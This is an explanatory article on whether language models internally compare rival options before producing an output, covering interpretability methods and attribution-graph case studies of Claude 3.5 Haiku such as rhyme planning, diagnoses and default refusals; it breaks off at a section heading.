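# Do language models compare options internally before acting? The evidence from mechanistic interpretability

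## What it would mean for a model to compare options internally

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Each run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass. This loop produces a chat model's answers, its refusals and the commands it uses to operate other software.

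A model could come to refuse a request through quite different internal processes. It might represent both a refusal and an answer at once, each with a strength that reflects the reasons for it, and produce the stronger one. Or a conspicuous word in the request might trigger the refusal directly, without the model ever representing an answer as an alternative. For example, when a model declines to explain how a certain poison works, the danger of the request may have outweighed its usefulness in the internal computation, or the word "poison" may have been enough. The two processes would look the same from outside on most requests, but would lead to different responses on unusual ones, such as a worried parent's question about a cleaning product.

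Mechanistic interpretability research tries to settle such questions by looking inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Researchers analyse the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it turns the text into the probabilities.

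### How a transformer produces a token

The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The now standard picture of what happens in the stack comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every component of every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. After $L$ layers the vector at a position is therefore a plain sum:

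$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the position's starting vector, and the other terms are what the components added to it. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head computes weights for that position and all earlier ones by comparing the current position's "query" vector with the "key" vector of each. It then copies over a mixture of their contents in proportion to the weights. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It projects the vector into a much wider space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Barez and colleagues associate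 MLPs with transforming information and retrieving facts, and attention with routing information.

Since attention can only look backwards, the last position is the only one with access to the whole text, and the prediction of the next token comes from there. A final matrix, the unembedding, has one column for each token in the vocabulary. As *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out, the raw score of a token $w$, its logit, is the final residual vector multiplied by that token's own column: $z_w = h_L \cdot u_w$. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

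$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, if we leave aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. We can therefore calculate how much each head and each MLP raised or lowered a given token's logit. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses this point to justify looking at directions in the residual stream instead of absolute values. If there are only two possible tokens, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is its logit minus the second token's logit. The probability is 0.5 when the logits are equal and about 0.73 when $d$ is 1.

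### Why a spread of probabilities is not yet a comparison

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability on every input, whatever the network computed beforehand. So a model that assigns 0.73 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.27 to one that opens an answer has not necessarily compared the two options.

A bigram model, one of the simplest kinds of language model, is a table of which word follows which. In the example from Nautilus' *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI*, the model records during training that "grass" is the word that most often follows "green", and reproduces that pattern when it generates text. Its row for "green" would hold a probability for "grass", a smaller one for "tea", and a still smaller one for "light". These probabilities are frequencies copied from a table, and only the last word of the current sentence affects them, even though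 they look like options with different strengths.

Large models contain something close to such a table. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes small subsets of parameters in trained transformers that predict the next token from the current one alone. They make up less than 0.2% of the parameters and are mostly in the first MLP layer. Removing them badly damages the model's predictions. Models do much more than this, but some of the spread in their output probably comes from this kind of lookup, and the output probabilities alone do not show how much.

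Softmax is itself a comparison, since a token's probability depends on its logit relative to all the others. But a bigram table and the most capable language model use the same softmax formula, so softmax can't be used to tell them apart. The important difference is which facts about the request went into each logit.

Finding several candidate tokens midway through the network also doesn't settle whether the model compares options. A technique called the logit lens finds such candidates by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the computation stopped there. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C may enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6, and later layers then raise it to first place, which resembles a set of options narrowing to one. However, earlier layers may store information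 in a format that the unembedding matrix misreads. Even an accurate reading shows only that the tokens can be recovered from the activations, not that later layers used them.

### Probing, steering and patching

Researchers have three main ways of studying that separate matter, and the studies of planning, refusal and conflicting values all use some mix of them. One is to look for features, which are recurring patterns of activity that people can label, such as "rabbit" or "harmful request". A feature often corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations, and the size of an activation vector's component along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Features seldom match single neurons, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

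A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text with the property being studied, and fits a set of weights that predict the label. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used probes on rhyming couplets. After a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might write a second line ending in "night". The probe received only the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and had to predict the rhyme word. Ma and Rui fitted it on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200 others. High accuracy on held-out texts means that the information can be decoded from the activations. This test still needs a control, because a flexible classifier can find patterns in noise. Barez and colleagues recommend fitting the same kind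 of probe to randomly assigned labels and counting only the accuracy above that baseline.

In steering, the researcher intervenes on the model by adding a vector to its activations during a forward pass, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, and observes how the behaviour changes as the strength $\alpha$ varies. The vector $v$ is most commonly a difference of means, which is the average activation over prompts that produce the behaviour minus the average over prompts that do not. If adding the vector reliably produces the behaviour, the vector has a causal influence, but it is much harder to tell how it does so. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may act on several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use, and that a vector that works on one set of prompts can fail on another.

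Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the same model computed on a different text. In the couplet study, Ma and Rui ran a model on a line with one rhyme sound, stored the vector at one layer and position, and inserted it at the same place while the model completed a line with another rhyme sound. If the completion then ends on the first rhyme sound, the vector carried the rhyme information and later computation used it. In general, one chooses a measure $M$ of the output, such as the difference between two logits, and defines a component's effect as the drop in $M$ when its activation is replaced. An advantage of patching over steering is that the network does produce the substituted activation on some text, though it may be unusual in the new context.

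A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the model's task does not require. This could easily happen in the couplets. Attention at the line break may copy information from the last word, including its rhyme sound. A probe could then find the rhyme sound at the line break even if every later position gets it directly from the last word. Ma and Rui therefore distinguish a "planning-compatible representation", which a probe can decode, from a "causally active planning site", where patching redirects the output. Most of the models in their study had the first at the line break but not the second.

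For some purposes, it is enough that a signal can be decoded from a model's internal states. An alarm for dangerous states, for example, only has to be accurate, even if the model doesn't use the signal it detects. Claiming that a model compared two options also requires evidence that the model used the decoded information, because the claim is about how the model produced its output.

Conversely, if researchers erase a piece of information and the behaviour stays the same, this does not prove that the model wasn't using it. They can erase it, for instance, by removing the component of each activation that lies along the probe's direction. But networks often carry the same information along several routes, so the model may have used a second copy.

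### Four tests for comparison

Put together, these distinctions suggest what one would have to find inside a model before saying that it compares options:

1. The activations hold at least two options together, in the same forward pass.
2. Those options causally affect the output.
3. The strength of each option depends on the reasons relevant to it.
4. Which option wins depends on their relative strength.

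The combined list of criteria is specific to this reference, and the field has not agreed on it as a standard. Parts of it closely resemble criteria in published work.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require causal evidence for latent planning, meaning planning that a model does without writing it down. A model plans forward if it has an internal representation of a token or concept that causes it to produce that token more than one step later. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to produce a context in which the token fits. For example, a model will continue "The capital of Texas" with "is" and then "Austin". If a representation of Austin is already active at "Texas", and deleting it stops the model from naming the city, the model meets the forward condition. It probably doesn't meet the backward condition, because "is" would follow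 whatever the capital was. But after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must write "an" if the next word is going to be "accountant". If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write both words, it meets both conditions.

Hanna and Ameisen also explain why a successful probe for a future token is not enough to show planning. If a model always counted 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could easily predict the later numbers, but nobody would say the model was planning. Their two conditions are stricter than the causal test in the list above because the representation must affect the words leading to the goal as well as the goal itself. They are weaker in another respect because they require only one goal. A model that settled on "accountant" immediately, with no alternative ever active, would meet both conditions.

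*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) borrows from control engineering the notion of a planner that is forward-looking and "branch-aware". Forward-looking means that its present steps serve longer-term ends. Branch-aware means that it maintains several plausible futures and compares them before committing to one, which requires both that the options be present together and that one be selected by comparison. The paper's measurements are narrower than this definition. They use mutual information, a statistic of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, computed between compressed summaries of the model's internal states. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not read it as a direct measure of planning. It can indicate that information about an unused continuation is present, but not that the model used that information in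 making the selection.

Neither definition includes reasons. This omission matters a great deal for refusals and actions with consequences, but hardly at all for rhymes and routes through a graph, where the constraint that makes a continuation good is built into the task.

The tests call for different experiments. A well-controlled probe can support the claim that two options are present together. To show that both affect the output, researchers need to intervene on each, including the one that lost. If deleting the losing option never changes any probability, it was a by-product. The results are unlikely to be clean. Barez and colleagues note that circuits, the sets of components researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, typically account for 60 to 80% of the variance in that behaviour.

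To test whether an option's strength depends on reasons, an experimenter has to change the reasons, either in the prompt or in the activations that represent them, and check whether the strength of the relevant option changes as expected. If the model selects options by relative strength, then strengthening the losing option should flip the outcome at about the point where it overtakes the other, and strengthening both equally should not change the outcome. With a veto, where the network refuses whenever its estimate of harm passes a fixed level, strengthening the case for answering would make no difference above that level.

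### Three ways to arrive at the same refusal

An invented example shows how easily quite different mechanisms can be mistaken for one another. Let $b$ be the benefit of answering a request and $h$ the harm, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $c$ be 1 if the request contains an alarming word and 0 otherwise. Three hypothetical models each compute a score for complying and a score for refusing, then pass both through a softmax. The first, a weigher, scores complying at $2b$ and refusing at $3h$. The second, a harm detector, scores complying at a constant 2 and refusing at $3h$. The third, a cue trigger, scores complying at a constant 2 and refusing at $3c$.

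| Request | Weigher refuses | Harm detector refuses | Cue trigger refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, h = 1, c = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| b = 1, h = 0, c = 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| b = 1, h = 1, c = 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| b = 1, h = 0.5, c = 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| b = 0.25, h = 0.5, c = 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

When a harmful request uses alarming words and answering it would have a real benefit, all three have a refusal score of 3 against 2 and refuse with probability 0.73. When the alarming word remains but the request is harmless, as in a gardener's question about how to kill weeds, the cue trigger still refuses with probability 0.73, while the other two drop to 0.12. The cue trigger is a shortcut in the sense that interpretability researchers care about, a path from a salient surface cue to a response that bypasses the considerations that should decide it. It will also usually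 comply with a harmful request in bland language.

When the benefit is fixed at 1, the weigher and the harm detector have identical scores at every level of harm, so telling them apart requires holding the harm fixed and changing the benefit. At $h = 0.5$, lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.25 raises the weigher's score from 0.38 to 0.73, because answering now has less benefit. The harm detector's score stays at 0.38.

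Steering and probing would do little to distinguish these three models. All three hold two scores at once, both scores affect the output, and the higher one is more likely to win. Adding 1 to the refusal score makes refusals more frequent in all three, so a successful steering experiment is compatible with any of them. A probe for benefit might also succeed in all three, since the text of the request contains that information and the network may encode it without using it. The weigher differs from the other two because each of its scores depends on the reason that bears on it.

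A fourth model computes the single number $3h - 2b$, uses it as the score for refusing, and leaves the score for complying at 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so this model's probabilities match the weigher's on every request. It takes both reasons into account but doesn't represent two options internally. Whether that counts as a comparison is partly a matter of definition. Because prompts alone can't distinguish this model from the weigher, a researcher who wants to claim that a model holds rival options has to look at its activations.

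In ordinary collections of prompts, dangerous requests tend to contain dangerous words and offer little benefit, while harmless requests tend to do the opposite. An experiment that contrasts the two groups will therefore give similar results for the weigher, the harm detector and the cue trigger. Only an experiment that varies each consideration separately can tell the three apart. This is hard to do with real text because a sentence that explains why somebody needs to pick a lock raises the benefit of an answer and usually also lowers the apparent harm.

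## Tracing rival rhymes and rival diagnoses inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A researcher can trace a model's computation on a single prompt, from the input tokens to the output, instead of contrasting two groups of prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, does this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. Its main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. In two of its case studies, a rhyming couplet and a medical diagnosis, the team found features for an option the model did not choose alongside features for the one it did.

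### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method in a companion paper. Because a diagram of single neurons would be close to unreadable, the researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with features that are easier to label. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual vector at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

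$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what each feature responds to, JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and the decoder matrices $W_{\text{dec}}$ determine what each active feature adds to the reconstructed MLP outputs. Training minimises the gap between $\hat y^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty for using many features at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Its reconstruction is far from perfect, with a normalised error of 21.7%.

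Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add back any difference between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention weights and the layer normalisation scaling factors from the original model's run and treat them as constants. The corrected version then reproduces the original's output exactly on that one prompt.

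Freezing these parts has a mathematical benefit, because the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a fixed weight, and the target's input $h_t$ is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

In a made-up example, a rhyme feature contributes 3 to a "rabbit" feature, an animal feature contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes −0.5. The "rabbit" feature receives 4 in total, and we can see where all of it came from.

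A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". In one example, the 18-layer model correctly abbreviates the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. The researchers merged them because only the initial D matters for the abbreviation.

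The graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output by a different route than the original. As a last step, Lindsey and colleagues therefore suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. For example, when they suppressed the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics", the features for producing the letters "DA" became weaker, as expected. They settled on their labels and groups before measuring such effects. They put most weight on changes in the output, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features.

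### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise such a line, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. The graph for the last word should then show rhyme and meaning combining at the final position. Or the model could activate candidate endings before it starts the line and write towards one of them. The researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model did not plan, according to Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

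An important part of the graph traced back from "rabbit" was at the line break, before the first word of the second line. Features on the last token of the first line fed features for rhymes with that token's sound, which in turn fed features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate-word features had positive edges to features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the line.

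To test this in Haiku itself, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, repeating the intervention at one token position after another. The intervention changed the probability of the final word only when they applied it at the line break. They also suppressed "rabbit" at the line break and had Haiku generate the whole line again, and the new line ended in "habit".

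The words before the ending also changed. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" replaced this transition with one that leads naturally to "habit". The "rabbit" features therefore affected both the target word and the words before it, which is what Hanna and Ameisen require for backward planning.

To test whether the effect was limited to one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 random poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases, or 35 out of 50 if they tried each word once in each poem. They seem to have counted a little generously, since one of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "hare". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the words in the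 other half, or Haiku may not always plan.

The 70% figure shows that when researchers insert a word representation at the line break, later computation follows it. It doesn't measure how often Haiku represents two candidates there on its own. The "about half" figure doesn't measure this either, because it includes cases with only one planned word. The result may not carry over to other models, since most of those in Ma and Rui's couplet study had no causally active planning site at the line break.

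### How the couplet fares on the four tests

The first test requires the activations to represent at least two options at once. The couplet example meets this requirement because the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same position in the same forward pass.

The second test requires the options to affect the output. The evidence for "rabbit" is about as strong as any in this field, but the evidence for "habit" is less direct. The line ended in "habit" when the "rabbit" features were suppressed, and the simplest explanation is that the already active "habit" features caused this. But the rhyme features were also still active, and they could have led to "habit" later in the line even if the "habit" features at the line break had no effect. Suppressing both candidates without injecting anything could rule this out. If the line then ended in a third rhyme, that would show that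 the "habit" features had caused the line to end in "habit".

The third test is whether each option's strength depends on the relevant reasons, and the couplet provides only partial evidence. Both candidates depend on the rhyme, and the researchers could change the final word by injecting a different rhyme scheme. But both words rhyme with "grab it" equally well, so the rhyme cannot explain why the model chose "rabbit". The obvious reason is that rabbits go with carrots. Lindsey and colleagues had expected features for meaning to contribute to the choice of word, but in the circuit they described, they traced the candidates to the rhyme sound and did not identify what put "rabbit" ahead.

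The fourth test is whether the winner depends on the options' relative strength. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "rabbit" has strength 3 at the line break and "habit" has strength 2. In a race, the model writes towards whichever is stronger. In a backup arrangement, it writes towards "rabbit" whenever "rabbit" is present at all, and uses "habit" only if "rabbit" is missing. Removing "rabbit" completely is a poor way to tell these apart, because both arrangements then produce "habit". Reducing "rabbit" to 1.5 works better, because the race then produces "habit" while the backup arrangement still produces "rabbit".

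Such a graded experiment is feasible. In another case study, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced its "antonym" features with "synonym" features. The model switched to giving synonyms when the synonym features were at about four times their strength in an ordinary prompt, and this threshold was similar in all three languages. But the result also suggests caution about taking such thresholds literally, because normal strength should have been enough if the identified features were all that mattered.

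Injecting "green" produced a sensible line that ended in "green", even though the word doesn't rhyme with "grab it". If a later step checked candidates against the rhyme scheme, one might expect it to reject "green", though the injection may have been too strong for such a check to matter. Still, the result fits a simpler picture, in which the rhyme determines which candidates become active and the rest of the line then follows whichever word is strongly represented.

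Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku was "considering multiple alternatives". Their evidence supports this in the sense that two candidate words were active and shifting the balance between them changed the line, but it doesn't show that the model compared the two words. The edges they describe run from the rhyme to the candidates and from the candidates to the output, and they report no component that takes both candidates as inputs and passes on the better one.

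### Preeclampsia and its alternative

Diagnoses, unlike rhymes, have evidence for and against them. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Haiku had to name one further symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure.

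Features for preeclampsia were active even though the word did not appear in the prompt. Their largest input by far came from features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure and then the other findings. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active at the same time. These disorders are a reasonable alternative because they can also cause pain in the upper right abdomen. The preeclampsia features then fed into features for further signs of the condition, including the two that Haiku was most likely to name.

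When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off. Haiku's most likely answer became a question about decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease, the alternative diagnosis.

The options in this case are the two diagnoses. The two questions that Haiku was most likely to ask don't count as rival options, because both come from preeclampsia. The diagnoses pass the first test in the same way as the rhymes. On the second test, inhibiting preeclampsia directly changed the answer, and the appearance of the gallbladder question suggests that the alternative diagnosis could affect the output too.

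The case does better than the couplet on the third test, because the graph links the leading diagnosis to separate findings, and the sizes of the links make medical sense. Preeclampsia ordinarily requires pregnancy, so pregnancy should matter most. However, these links come from the graph, and the experiment that Lindsey and colleagues describe changed the diagnosis but not the findings. A more direct test would suppress only the pregnancy features, or describe the same patient as not pregnant, and check whether the gallbladder features overtake the preeclampsia features.

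The fourth test remains open, as it does for the couplet. Haiku based its question on the stronger diagnosis, and removing that diagnosis made it use the other one. This would happen whether the two diagnoses were competing or the weaker one was only a backup.

The diagnosis example has a further problem that the couplet doesn't, because the model could choose its question without using the alternative diagnosis at all. The graph shows a direct route from the findings to preeclampsia, and from preeclampsia to its typical signs, which include visual disturbances. A doctor who can ask only one question should normally pick one that helps tell the candidate diagnoses apart, and asking about visual disturbances also does this, since gallbladder disease doesn't usually affect vision. The same question could therefore come from either process.

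### Chest pain and the difference between adding and comparing

Another medical prompt shows this problem more clearly. It describes a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness that has worsened over a month, and swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The heart failure features received input from features for ankle swelling and shortness of breath, but the acute coronary syndrome features received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms.

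Asking about chest pain makes sense here because acute coronary syndrome typically causes it and heart failure does so less often. However, both diagnoses contributed to the answer, along with features for cardiovascular symptoms in general. Lindsey and colleagues say they cannot tell from the graph whether the model was reasoning about how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis, or whether it mattered that acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening.

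An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose two diseases are equally likely. Symptom S occurs in 80% of patients with either disease, while symptom D occurs in 90% of patients with the first and 10% of patients with the second. One simple mechanism adds up the support that each disease gives to each symptom:

| Symptom to ask about | Summed support | Probability of the first disease if the patient has it |
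|---|---|---|
| S | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 |

With the adding mechanism, the model asks about S, which is useless for diagnosis because the two diseases remain equally likely whatever the patient answers. A model that compares the diseases asks about D instead. Both mechanisms represent both diseases, and each disease affects the output in both, so neither finding the disease features nor running an ordinary suppression experiment can show which mechanism the model uses.

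In the chest-pain graph, both diagnoses raise the same answer, which is what the adding mechanism would produce. This doesn't rule out comparison, because a comparing mechanism would also have to use both diagnoses. Researchers could test which mechanism the model uses with cases in which the most likely symptom and the most informative symptom are different.

A third prompt, about a woman with a sudden severe headache, provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. Haiku suggested asking about neck stiffness, and the graph showed features for bleeding around the brain. Features for symptoms of meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not especially likely, and part of their input came from the bleeding features. If the model were weighing the two diagnoses against each other, evidence for one would normally count against the other. Here the bleeding features strengthened the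 meningitis features, probably because both conditions cause a stiff neck. Lindsey and colleagues say that Haiku's medical answers seem to draw on many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

### Where a comparing step could be hidden

None of these case studies identifies a step that compares two options, possibly because Haiku has no such step. Its output could instead reflect many separate contributions to the residual stream, with the final softmax favouring the option that has the most support. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), a philosophical paper that draws on interpretability research, defends a view of this kind. It likens a language model to a jury that works in relays, in which each group of jurors reads the notes on a common table and adds its own, and nobody presides. The jury can reach a verdict even though no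 juror has weighed the whole case.

A system like that could still pass the fourth test, because the outcome would depend on how much support each option had accumulated. Comparison in this sense doesn't require a dedicated component. The difference can still matter, though. In the chest-pain case, accumulated support is enough to pick the more likely diagnosis, but picking the question that best separates two diagnoses requires using the relation between them.

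The other explanation is that the method missed the step. Its most serious gap is attention. Attribution graphs treat the attention weights as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. Haiku answered (B), which stood for 1945. The graph traced the answer to features on the tokens after "(B)" but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, even though the task consisted entirely of choosing between listed options. The team later found three features that are active on correct options and showed by intervention that they play a crucial role.

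Another limitation is that attribution graphs show only features that are active on the prompt. If one option strongly suppressed another, the suppressed option would not appear in the graph, even though the suppression had decided the outcome. The graphs are therefore better at finding rivals that are active together, like "rabbit" and "habit", than rivals that suppress each other. Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand, but they first have to guess which of tens of millions might matter. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the features behind Haiku's default tendency to say that it cannot answer, by comparing pairs of prompts.

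The cross-layer design can also hide interactions that unfold over several layers. For a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues compared their graph with one built from a separate transcoder for each layer. In the layer-by-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthened each other. The cross-layer graph collapsed these repeated steps, so it didn't show the interaction. They point out that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph misdescribes it. The cross-layer graph could presumably also hide two options repeatedly weakening each other.

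Even the parts a graph does show are approximate. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. This is a reason to trust the couplet and preeclampsia results mainly where the researchers changed the model's actual output.

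Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples, which they call existence proofs, from the successes. The couplet and the preeclampsia case are good evidence that Haiku can hold two options at once, but they don't show how often it does so. Choosing from the successes may also favour this finding, since a graph with two recognisable candidates is easier to interpret and more interesting to report than one in which the runner-up is spread over error nodes.

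### Attribution graphs on other models

By October 2026, Claude 3.5 Haiku was two years old and much more capable models had replaced it. The method has spread since the original papers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced software for making the graphs on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graphs, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which also takes images as input, although human experts still had to derive the final circuit from each graph.

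The most relevant improvement is a way to explain why a model attends to a given position. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain this in terms of interactions between features and add that information to the graph. This addresses the gap that the multiple-choice example exposed. If a model compares options through attention, the newer graphs might show it. The 2025 account of the rhymes and diagnoses in Haiku relied on the older graphs.

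Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, might also compare approaches when they break off with "Wait" and try a different one. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) includes an attribution graph for such a moment. The largest contributions to "Wait" came from features that promote words of this kind. The rest of the input to these hesitation features came directly from the tokens of the text. We can conclude little from this about whether an alternative was active, because the graph folds the computations of the underlying base model into its edges. The model could have assessed its current approach there without the assessment appearing as a node.

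*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier on the structure of these graphs to predict whether a written reasoning step is correct. If this works reliably, the structure carries information about the quality of the computation. But a step can be correct without involving rival options, so the classifier's success would not show that the model compares them.

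Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs among the practical tools used to investigate the model's behaviour in its alignment assessment. The method is therefore usable on a larger and much more capable model than Haiku, but researchers would have to test specifically whether such a model holds and compares rival options.

The closest later parallel to "rabbit" and "habit" comes from Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open-weight model from Google. A researcher can need one or two hours to label a single attribution graph, so in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model label and group the features, for 3 to 61 cents per graph. They then produced graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text with Gemma-2-2B. Another language model rated how interesting the graphs were, leaving ten for the researchers to read, and they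 singled out two.

One of the two graphs was for a sentence that says *La Maison en Petits Cubes* won an Academy Award but stops after the word "Best". The model's top prediction was "Animated", and its other likely continuations were also award categories, such as documentary. The graph contained a separate group of features for each category. Patel and colleagues take this to suggest that the model promotes several plausible continuations in parallel. They treat circuit tracing in general as a way to generate hypotheses.

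The example is evidence for the first of the four tests in a second model, with options that the researchers had not chosen in advance. Because the filter looked for interesting graphs, finding two in 1,000 doesn't show how common rival options are. The result might also have an explanation close to the bigram table: the phrase "Academy Award for Best" might activate all the common categories in any sentence, and the film's title might then strengthen animation. To test this, one could replace the title with that of a documentary and see whether the balance between the groups shifts, then suppress the animation features and see whether the documentary category becomes dominant.

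## Default answers, overrides and shortcuts inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the rhyme and diagnosis cases, Lindsey and colleagues found two recognisable options active at once in Haiku, but they found no step that compared them. They also traced circuits in which one response is active from the start and the model gives it unless something suppresses it. Their main example concerns questions the model can't answer.

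### An apology that is on by default

A model trained only to continue text will tend to guess. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual dialogue format, Haiku continued with "pickleball". This is reasonable, since a sentence that starts this way normally ends in the name of a sport. Fine-tuning discourages such guesses when the model acts as an assistant. When a user asked in a dialogue for a one-word answer to which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and wrote that it could not find a record of such a sports figure.

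The attribution graph for the first token of the apology contains two pathways. In one, features for sports activate features that promote the name of a sport. In the other, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. These features are active in texts where an assistant doubts the premise of a question or lacks the information to answer it. They receive direct input from features that respond to almost any dialogue between a human and an assistant, so the apology seems to have support before the content of the question plays any role.

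A group of "unfamiliar name" features adds to this support. These features receive input from the individual tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names, which suggests that the network also treats names as unfamiliar by default.

The researchers then replaced Batkin with Michael Jordan, and Haiku answered "Basketball". Features specific to Michael Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features, leaving them inactive or more weakly active. On this account, Haiku apologises by default, and it did so for Batkin because nothing suppressed that response.

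### Switching the default off and on

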